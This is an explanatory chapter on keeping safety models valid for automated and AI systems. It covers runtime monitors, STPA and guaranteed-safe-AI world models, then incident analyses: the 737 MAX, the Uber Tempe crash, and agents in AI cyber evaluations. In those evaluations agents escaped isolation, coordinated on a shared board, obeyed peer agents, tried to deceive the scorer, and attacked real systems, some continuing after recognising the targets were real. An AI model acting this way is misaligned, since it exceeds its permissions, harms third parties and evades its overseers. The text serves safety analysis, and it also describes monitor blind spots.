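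### Leaving the network unknown and limiting it

*Runtime assurance* is a design in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller, such as a trained network, before the system crosses a safety limit. The monitor measures the system's state many times a second. A switching condition determines when the network must hand control to a backup controller, whose action engineers have analysed in advance. The safety proof has two parts, neither of which depends on the network's weights. The first is that while the condition allows the network to act, nothing it does before the next check can put the system in a state from which the backup cannot recover it. The second is that the backup, once it takes over, always brings the system to a safe state.

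For the emergency brake, the backup is full braking and the switching condition is a distance. A car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* and a delay *t* before the brakes act needs

*D* = *v*²/2*a* + *vt*

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.5 seconds, this is 25 + 10 = 35 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it must act slightly earlier, because the network could accelerate until the next check. With an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the limit rises to about 38 metres. Ignoring this small margin, the monitor lets the network do as it likes beyond 35 metres and brakes at 35.

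If the road allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 + 10 = 60 metres to stop, and the monitor acts 25 metres too late.

| Deceleration the road allows (m/s²) | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Speed at impact if the monitor acts at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 m | 0 (the car just stops) |
| 6 | 43 m | 10 m/s |
| 4 | 60 m | 14 m/s |
| 2 | 110 m | 17 m/s |
| 1 | 210 m | 19 m/s |

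The proof that the car stops is valid for *a* = 8 in every row, so the monitor has the same mistake about grip as the hand-written brake. But engineers know exactly which numbers to check for the monitor, and they couldn't draw up such a list for the network. They can measure the deceleration on wet asphalt and with worn tyres, time the brakes and test the radar's distance error.

Engineers also have to choose how pessimistic the monitor should be. A monitor that always assumes *a* = 1 takes over at 210 metres, so the network would hardly ever drive. A monitor that estimates grip while driving can let the network drive more often, but engineers must then validate that estimate as part of the model.

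### STPA applied to a monitored flight controller

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied STPA to such a design before it was built. They planned a test flight in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A runtime assurance system prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the permitted airspace. A second monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if values such as speed, roll or load exceed their limits, and the pilot can take over at any time.

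The team distinguishes monitors that switch to a planned manoeuvre, monitors that stay in control until some criterion is met, and filters, which correct the network's command slightly. It chose a filter. If the network outputs the command *u*_des, the filter sends the command *u* that minimises ‖*u*_des − *u*‖² among all commands that satisfy the safety constraints. The constraints have to account for future motion, because a wingman that is exactly at the minimum distance and closing fast hasn't yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. Similarly, a car 36 metres from a van on a wet road may already be certain to hit it.

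The analysis lists five losses, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards:

- the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain
- it goes out of control
- it leaves the permitted airspace
- it makes a manoeuvre violent enough to harm the pilot or the airframe
- it loses the test data
- it doesn't carry out the planned operations

The team derived requirements for the filter from the unsafe control actions. The filter must correct any command that would break the minimum separation or take the aircraft out of the permitted airspace. Its manoeuvres must stay within the limits of the airframe and the pilot's body, and it must intervene only when necessary. If it fails or can't find a safe command, it must warn the pilot and send an error signal that automatically switches control to the pilot. None of these requirements depends on why the network gave a bad command.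 In the published case studies without a monitor, analysts had to guess the reason to complete their loss scenarios.

Hobbs and colleagues also used STPA to find gaps around the filter. The pilot or engineer can enter a new airspace boundary during the flight, and the analysis showed that the system must first check that the aircraft is far enough from it to turn in time. The analysis also revealed missing feedback signals between the crew, the network and the filter. They did not specify several values, including how often the filter must run, how much noise and delay it must tolerate and what rates of missed and needless interventions are acceptable. The flight was hypothetical, so their study contains no data on how well the filter would work.

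Their control diagram shows that the network, the filter, the second monitor and the pilot all receive the same position reports. If the lead aircraft reports a wrong position, the network and every automatic safeguard will use the same wrong data, a weakness that a proof about the filter would not reveal. The team therefore requires both aircraft to check the reports for plausibility, with contingency plans for when a check fails, and admits that writing those plans is not trivial. It also assumes daylight, good visibility, no hostile interference, no nearby traffic except perhaps a plane taking photographs, and a crew that notices when conditions change. These are strong assumptions, but the list is short and people can check most of them before take-off.

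### When a smaller model is enough

Runtime assurance moves the validity problem from the network to a smaller model whose parts engineers can measure. This works only if engineers can state the safety limit and every route to harm passes through the monitor.

The brake meets the first condition for a parked van but not for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, already inside the stopping distance. The limit therefore has to include an assumption about how people behave. The 35-metre monitor also fails the second condition because it can only add braking, so it can't prevent the network from braking hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind. The monitor must also measure distance without relying on the network's camera, or one misread image could make both fail.

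Both conditions are much harder to meet with a coding agent. Developers can state limits such as "no connections outside this network" and monitor every connection they know of, but they can't state "no harmful program" in a form a simple monitor could check. An agent may also find a route that nobody put in the diagram, as happened in July 2026 when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

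### Guaranteed safe AI and the model it needs

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of assurance to general AI systems. In their design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself doesn't have to be interpretable. The world model must include every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. This requirement applies the transfer condition for completeness claims to the whole world instead of a road.

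"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models, which people test against known scientific ones. At level 3, human experts audit the models fully. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

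People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them. This avoids false confidence but has the same drawback as assuming *a* = 1 on every road. If any pedestrian may step out at any moment, the only provably safe speed in a town is close to walking pace. The specification also adds to what the model must cover. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a model of what happens to people who follow the advice.

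Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a brake that makes ten decisions a second, an ε of one in a million means the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 96 per cent over an hour, but this lower bound falls below 3 per cent over 100 hours. Establishing that ε by the zero-failure bound would take about three million independent steps without a modelling error, and the figure would apply only to the kinds of road in the test.

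Their second, less convincing reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. A safety proof needs a model that includes every path to harm, whereas a planner's model only has to be right along the path it chooses, and the planner can correct mistakes on the way. An AI can also do serious damage without planning reliably.

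They also argue that the objection applies to every safety strategy, since all of them rest on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Making them explicit is worthwhile, but strategies differ greatly in how much they assume. The braking monitor needs a few numbers that engineers can measure on a test track, whereas a world model for a general assistant needs facts about medicine, markets and human reactions, many of which nobody knows.

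There has been progress since 2024, but on a small scale. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, points to research in which agents learn simplified models of their environment with a measurable error, which the (1 − ε)^*n* calculation needs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trains models to stand in for the camera and evaluates their fidelity separately from the verification. It applies them to TaxiNet and to a second controller that, like an emergency brake, acts on its speed and a distance estimated from camera images. The taxiing aircraft's state in that work is two numbers, its distance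 from the centreline and its heading error.

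## Accidents and incidents in which the system model was wrong

An accident can reveal that the model of the road used in a proof about a monitored brake is wrong, which the proof itself can't reveal. Investigators work backwards from the damage to what the designers had assumed. Sometimes they learn enough about both the assumed system and the real one to compare them, as they did for an airliner, a self-driving test car and two groups of AI agents.

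### Pilots who were supposed to react at once

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reported an angle above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reported angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

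Programmers wrote this rule, and it fits into a few sentences. The controllers whose behaviour Boeing misjudged were the pilots. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines Boeing's hazard assessment. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the problem from the turning trim wheel, the dropping nose or the heavier control column, counter it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It made the same assumptions for all its models, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

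Boeing tested the assumptions by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The engineers wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so they didn't simulate the fault behind it. But a false angle-of-attack reading that triggers MCAS also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had none of these warnings to deal with.

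The NTSB found that three 737 MAX crews responded differently from one another when their aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, the captain switched the electric trim off, on and off again, and the crew flew to their destination trimming by hand. On the same aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the automatic trim pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully towards the end, and all 189 people on board died. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, the readings differed by 59 degrees. Judging by the flight data, the crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but later switched it back on while struggling with an aircraft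 that was still out of trim. All 157 people on board died.

In STPA's terms, the model was wrong about the control behaviour of a human controller, and it lacked a context variable for the other alerts. This resembles the missing variable for grip, because Boeing tested its assumption only in the easier half of the cases. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and then started again. The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's repeated commands and its use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as separate safety issues.

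Boeing could have found the problem in the same simulator by feeding in a false sensor reading and letting it trigger the alerts. The chance of finding it would have depended on how many crews Boeing tested. If half of all crews would have coped, a test with one crew had a 50 per cent chance of revealing nothing, and a test with five crews had a 3 per cent chance. Since one of the three real crews landed safely, a small test might well have missed the problem. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots. The FAA and industry had called for better methods in a joint study in 2002, sixteen years before the first crash.

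Expert review was less likely to succeed because the reviewers didn't know MCAS well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and several countries' aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted (quoted by Reuters). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel thought the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, because it knew too little about what MCAS did.

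### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. This is the collision from the CAST experiment. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At that speed she was about 110 metres away, and a car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

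Part of the reason was a missing context. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that the software did not predict she would cross because she was not at a crosswalk. The software also kept reclassifying her, as "vehicle", "other" and eventually "bicycle", among other labels. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* explains that this mattered so much because the system restarted its tracking each time the label changed.

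Software needs an object's past positions to predict its path. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres sideways in two seconds, so two seconds of tracking would have shown that she was crossing. But after each new label, the software used only new positions, and a single position shows no movement. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it was planning to steer around an object that it treated as stationary.

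The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was moving at about 40 miles per hour. Its design ruled out emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, and left the response to the operator in the driver's seat. With full braking after a half-second delay, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 25 miles per hour instead of 39, with about 40 per cent of the actual impact energy.

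The operator had been looking towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Like Boeing's designers, Uber's had relied on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and less than five months before the crash had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

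A single test with a stand-in pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk could have exposed the missing context, if the software had failed on the stand-in as it did on the real pedestrian. A comparison with accident records would also have taken little effort, since people were already known to cross outside crosswalks. The NTSB describes the risk from the system's functional limitations as "anticipated" and found that Uber had not managed it adequately. Fortune reports that the unit had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division.

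Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have been early enough, but by then Uber's engineers knew exactly which case the software had to handle. The result doesn't show how the software would respond to a pedestrian who looks different from those its designers had in mind.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

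In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents in this evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough detail to draw the control structure OpenAI intended. Each agent was meant to work on one task inside its own isolated virtual computer, and a scorer would judge the result. The agents were meant to have no internet access and no connection to each other, and to fetch software only from an internal package service.

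In the real structure, that service connected the agents. Many of them used the same copy, where an agent could leave text for others to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way between 8 and 13 July. The service also gave them a route to the internet, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

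A correct diagram of 1,200 isolated agents contains 1,200 separate control loops. One shared message board adds 719,400 pairs of agents that can influence each other. Agents also began giving each other orders, which made some of them controllers of other agents. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated because an action might be unauthorised, then carried on after taking a peer's "GO" post as permission. Analysts working from the intended diagram would have found no other agent that could send such a command.

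The agents also had a wrong process model. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating, so they looked for ways to learn about the scorer or deceive it. METR considers this the main motive for the attack. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing, and an analyst who had read the real scoring code would have had less reason to expect it.

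OpenAI had also assumed that the tasks were solvable. Its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR says that the agents who looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. OpenAI could have listed the 198 tasks from its own results, but the list wouldn't have shown which were impossible and which were merely hard.

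**What validation could have found.** OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, and that agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. Testing for known flaws could not have found that route. The channel between agents was much easier to find. In its technical report, OpenAI says that when the first message board appeared in May, agents used the shared login it had given them and exploited no flaw. A reviewer could have found this channel by asking who can write to and read from each shared service. Analysts who over-approximate would assume that every service two agents share carries messages both ways until somebody shows that it doesn't.

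There was also direct evidence that the model was wrong. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a file.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders to a security alert linked it to agents using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop.
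- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the service offline. It then blocked known routes and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board.
- On 7 July, the evaluations resumed, and by the next day agents had a new board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and didn't act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They repaired the service and kept a system model in which the agents were alone.

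OpenAI also has monitoring software that reads the models' reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company tested it on a case whose outcome it already knew, and had used the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates, and their remit did not include the effectiveness of the safeguards. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. The channel certainly existed, but the figures for who assigned work to whom are estimates.

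### A test range with a live connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own evaluations for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find secret information on another machine. In Anthropic's system model, the exercises were simulations and nothing in them could reach the internet. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

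The system model again omitted a channel, but here the agents had no barrier to overcome. Anthropic also repeated its mistake in the instructions by telling the models that they had no internet access, so the engineers' wrong system model became part of the controller's process model. When the models came across real companies, they mostly assumed the companies were part of the exercise.

Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run could have revealed the open connection. Among the measures that Anthropic says would have helped are carefully validating all internet access paths, monitoring live and reading the logs more thoroughly. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, within two days of starting to look. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

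The three models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model concluded that it had broken into a real company and stopped. Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

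### How often are system models wrong?

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with a break-in, or about one in 23,500. None of the other cases has a denominator like this. The system model could have been wrong more often than break-ins occurred, because an open connection does no harm in a run where the AI model never uses it. If the AI model misuses an open connection in one of every 1,000 runs that have one, six break-ins suggest about 6,000 such runs; if it does so in one of every 100, they suggest about 600. The published figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

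The other cases are public because people died or a company was hacked, so they can't show how many systems run on equally wrong models without harm. Boeing made the same untested assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft, and the NTSB feared that other manufacturers had done so too. Someone who reads only about the 737 MAX crashes might therefore overestimate how often such assumptions lead to disaster. To find out how much they raise the risk, researchers would have to examine the safety assessments of aircraft that never crashed as carefully as investigators examined the 737 MAX's.

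Hindsight also makes the missing check look more obvious than it was. An investigator knows which alerts accompanied the false sensor reading, but an engineer testing pilots with every combination of 20 alerts would need more than a million simulator sessions. An engineer at Boeing could probably still have found the right combination beforehand, because simulating the cause of the fault instead of its effect would have produced the right alerts. It is much less clear whether an engineer could have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service in advance.

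The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A log would reduce the bias towards spectacular cases. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would also need to know the number of runs and inspect some of those without a logged incident.

### Ordinary errors and learned ones

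One can separate the errors by asking whether each would also exist if the controller were a hand-written program. This is better than counting the two AI incidents as evidence about trained controllers and the airliner as evidence about something else.

| Case | Errors that don't depend on training | What may have depended on training |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Untested assumptions about pilots, one sensor at a time | Nothing |
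| Tempe | No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk, tracking restarted at each new label, reliance on one operator | The wrong labels |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A shared service and login, unknown software flaws, monitors not running | Seeking out other agents, obeying them, refusing to give up |
| Anthropic | An open connection that both companies had overlooked | Attacking systems outside the exercise, continuing after recognising that they were real |

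Most of the entries in the middle column are kinds of error that safety engineers have known about for decades. In Tempe, even if a trained network produced the wrong labels, discarding the pedestrian's track whenever her label changed was an ordinary design decision. Engineers could have corrected it without knowing anything about the network's weights.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction, calling its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but there is a good argument for it, since a closed connection would have prevented all three incidents whatever the models did. But the research model stopped and Opus 4.7 continued, although the connection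 was equally open to both. In STPA, the open connection and the decision to continue belong in the same loss scenario, and engineers should repair both.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when models that had learned to work in teams carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Its investigators found that such communication became more frequent during a training run, as did attempts to probe the surrounding software for shortcuts. Training had rewarded some of this cheating. Nobody could have predicted these habits from a diagram of the evaluation, but analysts who included the training process in their system model, as Qi and colleagues propose, would have had a reason to ask whether team training might have side effects.

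The behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". An analyst who had observed only those agents, or only the model inside ChatGPT, would have described a much safer controller in the system model.

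Training also changes which ordinary errors matter. If a hand-written program never writes to a shared service, engineers can see this in the code and safely leave that channel out of the model. They can't safely omit it for a trained agent that looks for new routes when its task seems impossible.

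## Keeping the system model valid after deployment

Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong before the 737 MAX first carried passengers. A system model can also be right when a regulator approves the system and become wrong afterwards. The model for the trained brake could become wrong if the city lays smoother paving, electric scooters become common, or the engineers retrain the network. It could also become wrong if drivers start looking up later because the brake has always stopped the car in time, since the analysts assumed that drivers usually brake first.

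*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how such changes contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty on the ground, that pilots would obey TCAS if it contradicted a controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. For some time, the Swiss control centre had been working with fewer controllers than that at night. The airline involved had long failed to give its pilots this training, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking. Anyone who had compared these assumptions with daily practice could have found the mismatches before the collision.

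Software changes faster than staffing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a safety case in aviation or nuclear engineering stays largely settled until the next design change. But a company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not control when that change comes, because the supplier can update the model without notice.

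### A new network behind old monitors

Carlucci and colleagues call one of their accident patterns "model swap discontinuity". When a company upgrades its coding agent, the agent's range of behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitors keep the settings that suited the old model. This could happen if staff get access to a new model before the company has finished testing it or built suitable monitors.

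They contrast this with slow drift, in which staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but all of them respond to the same pressures, so they weaken several safeguards at once.

Swapping the agent can also make the monitoring data look better even if the new agent is no safer. Suppose the old agent takes 100 harmful actions a month and the monitor catches 95 of them. The new agent also takes 100, but they look different, and the monitor catches only 40. The staff see alerts fall by more than half and may conclude that the new agent is safer. They could test the monitor after each swap by planting known harmful actions and counting how many it catches. This test works only if the planted actions resemble the harmful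 actions the new agent would take.

Carlucci and colleagues have no operational data to confirm that these patterns occur. They suggest figures that an auditor could track, including the time taken to respond to an alert, the amount of agent-written code each reviewer handles, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

### Writing down what would prove the model wrong

Collecting more data doesn't by itself reveal a failing assumption. According to Leveson, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident. She proposes starting from the assumptions that the system's safety depends on. She defines a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that one of these assumptions is failing or has become dangerously weak. For each indicator, analysts record the assumption, how and when to check it, and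 what to do if it no longer holds. They also list *signposts*, which are foreseeable changes that should trigger a new analysis.

An entry for the trained brake might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | On a wet road, the network starts braking while the car can still stop at a deceleration of 4 m/s² |
| Indicator | Number of late starts, where the gap is below *v*²/8 + *v*/2 metres when the network commands braking with the wipers on |
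| When to check | Every month, across the fleet |
| Threshold | 20 late starts in 10,000 wet approaches |
| Action | Limit speed in rain and reopen the hazard analysis |
| Signposts | Retraining, a new camera, a new type of tyre |

At 20 metres per second, a start is late if the gap is under 60 metres. The threshold of 20 late starts a month assumes that the safety case allows one in 1,000 approaches, or 10 in a month of 10,000 approaches. If the true rate equals that limit, chance produces 20 or more late starts in fewer than one month in 200. If the rate triples, the fleet reaches the threshold in about 98 per cent of months.

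The total can still hide the fault that most worries the analysts. Suppose a tenth of the wet approaches happen in daylight, and the network, which responds to darkness instead of water, starts late in 1 in 100 of these but only 1 in 2,000 of those in the dark. The fleet then has about 10 late starts by day and 4 or 5 at night, together too few to reach the threshold, although the daytime rate is ten times what the safety case tolerates. Counting day and night separately would reveal this, but the engineers need a reason to split the data that way.

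Analysts can't monitor every assumption, and they often choose which to monitor by estimating how likely each is to fail. Leveson distrusts such estimates. Boeing, for example, assumed that a certain battery failure on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000. Leveson would rather ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This avoids false precision, but a great many assumptions about a car on public roads could plausibly fail, so analysts still have to set priorities. Leveson suggests ranking the assumptions by the severity of the related hazards.

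An indicator also needs someone who will act on it. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, an audit found many of the plant's safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company never made sure anyone fixed them. When the plant's staff turned off the refrigeration unit, they also raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold, which removed the early warning.

### Unknown scenarios and falsified claims

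Car makers have an international standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and stops on a motorway. Its standard, ISO 21448, names machine learning as an area where such errors are particularly relevant. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, summarise how a draft of the standard divides driving scenarios:

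| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the probability of hazardous scenarios in Area 2 and Area 3 to an acceptable level. When engineers discover that the brake acts late in daytime rain, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car is no safer until they repair the brake or restrict its use. The scenario can then move to Area 1. The 2022 edition added a clause on measures for the period after customers start using the function, including field monitoring.

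Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3 directly, and a target such as a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour limits only the total rate of failures. Yang and colleagues think completeness is "no longer theoretically impossible" if analysts treat scenarios as products of the interaction between the car and its environment in an STPA control structure, instead of as a list of inputs. This completeness is relative to the control structure and its model of the driving environment. They leave the details of that model to a later paper and say that, for simplicity, it uses only a few of the possible elements.

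UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires *safety performance indicators*, which connect field data to the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) quotes the standard's definition. Each indicator tests a particular claim in the safety case by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold. If the comparison fails, the claim has been falsified, according to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Twenty late starts in a month would therefore falsify the claim that the brake acts in time on wet roads, even if no car had hit anything.

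This gives the public a definite test, but the company largely decides how strict it is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as the safety case defines it, which gives whoever writes the safety case considerable latitude. If a company set the threshold at 200 late starts, almost nothing could falsify its claim.

### What fleets have shown

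Waymo has a low rate of injury crashes, but its engineers keep finding situations that their software handles badly. Crash rates measure harm and don't count these surprises. Most public evidence of them comes from recalls and individual incidents.

In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times since the start of the school year. At least five of these violations came after Waymo said it had updated its software, and the company filed a recall in December. The district found the violations with cameras on its buses, so its count didn't depend on whether the cars had recognised the stop signal. The count can't be turned into a failure rate because it leaves out the times when a Waymo waited for a stopped bus.

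On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in much of the city. By Waymo's account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and so many asked at once that the answers came late and cars blocked the streets. Waymo already knew about dark traffic lights, but its assumption about how many cars would need help at the same time was wrong. Data from ordinary days could not have tested that assumption, because on those days only a few lights fail, and they fail independently.

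In an older case, from October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and pulled over while dragging her about six metres. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that had driven 5 million miles would have had a 5 to 39 per cent chance of meeting this scenario at all, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence that the software could handle it. At the estimated rate, the same software would have met the scenario about 3 to 27 times in the 271 million miles that Waymo reports.

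These incidents show that fleets encounter scenarios after approval that the hazard analysis missed. To judge Area 3, engineers also need to know how quickly such discoveries are becoming rarer, which the incidents don't show. To measure that, companies would have to count every event their hazard analysis didn't cover, including harmless ones, and publish the count with the miles driven under each software version.

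### What monitoring misses

Indicators work best when a dangerous condition produces many harmless events before it produces a loss. For example, the brake will probably start late many times before a vehicle hits somebody. Some losses are not preceded by harmless events, and if they are also rare, the fleet may drive for years without any warning.

Engineers also can't detect an event through variables that the car doesn't log. The braking indicator counts a road as wet when the wipers are on. On a clear night with black ice the wipers are off, so the indicator never counts late braking on that ice. The monitoring then has the same gap as the analysts' system model. The school bus cameras in Austin avoided this problem because somebody else had installed them for another purpose.

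Other losses happen too quickly to stop. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software update in August 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Carlucci and colleagues identify a similar danger with coding agents, where the oversight team could stop an agent only after it has done the damage. They mention a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent that acts once a second takes 1,800 actions. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended, so the risk score may arrive after the company has accepted the code.

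### How long a frontier AI safety case lasts

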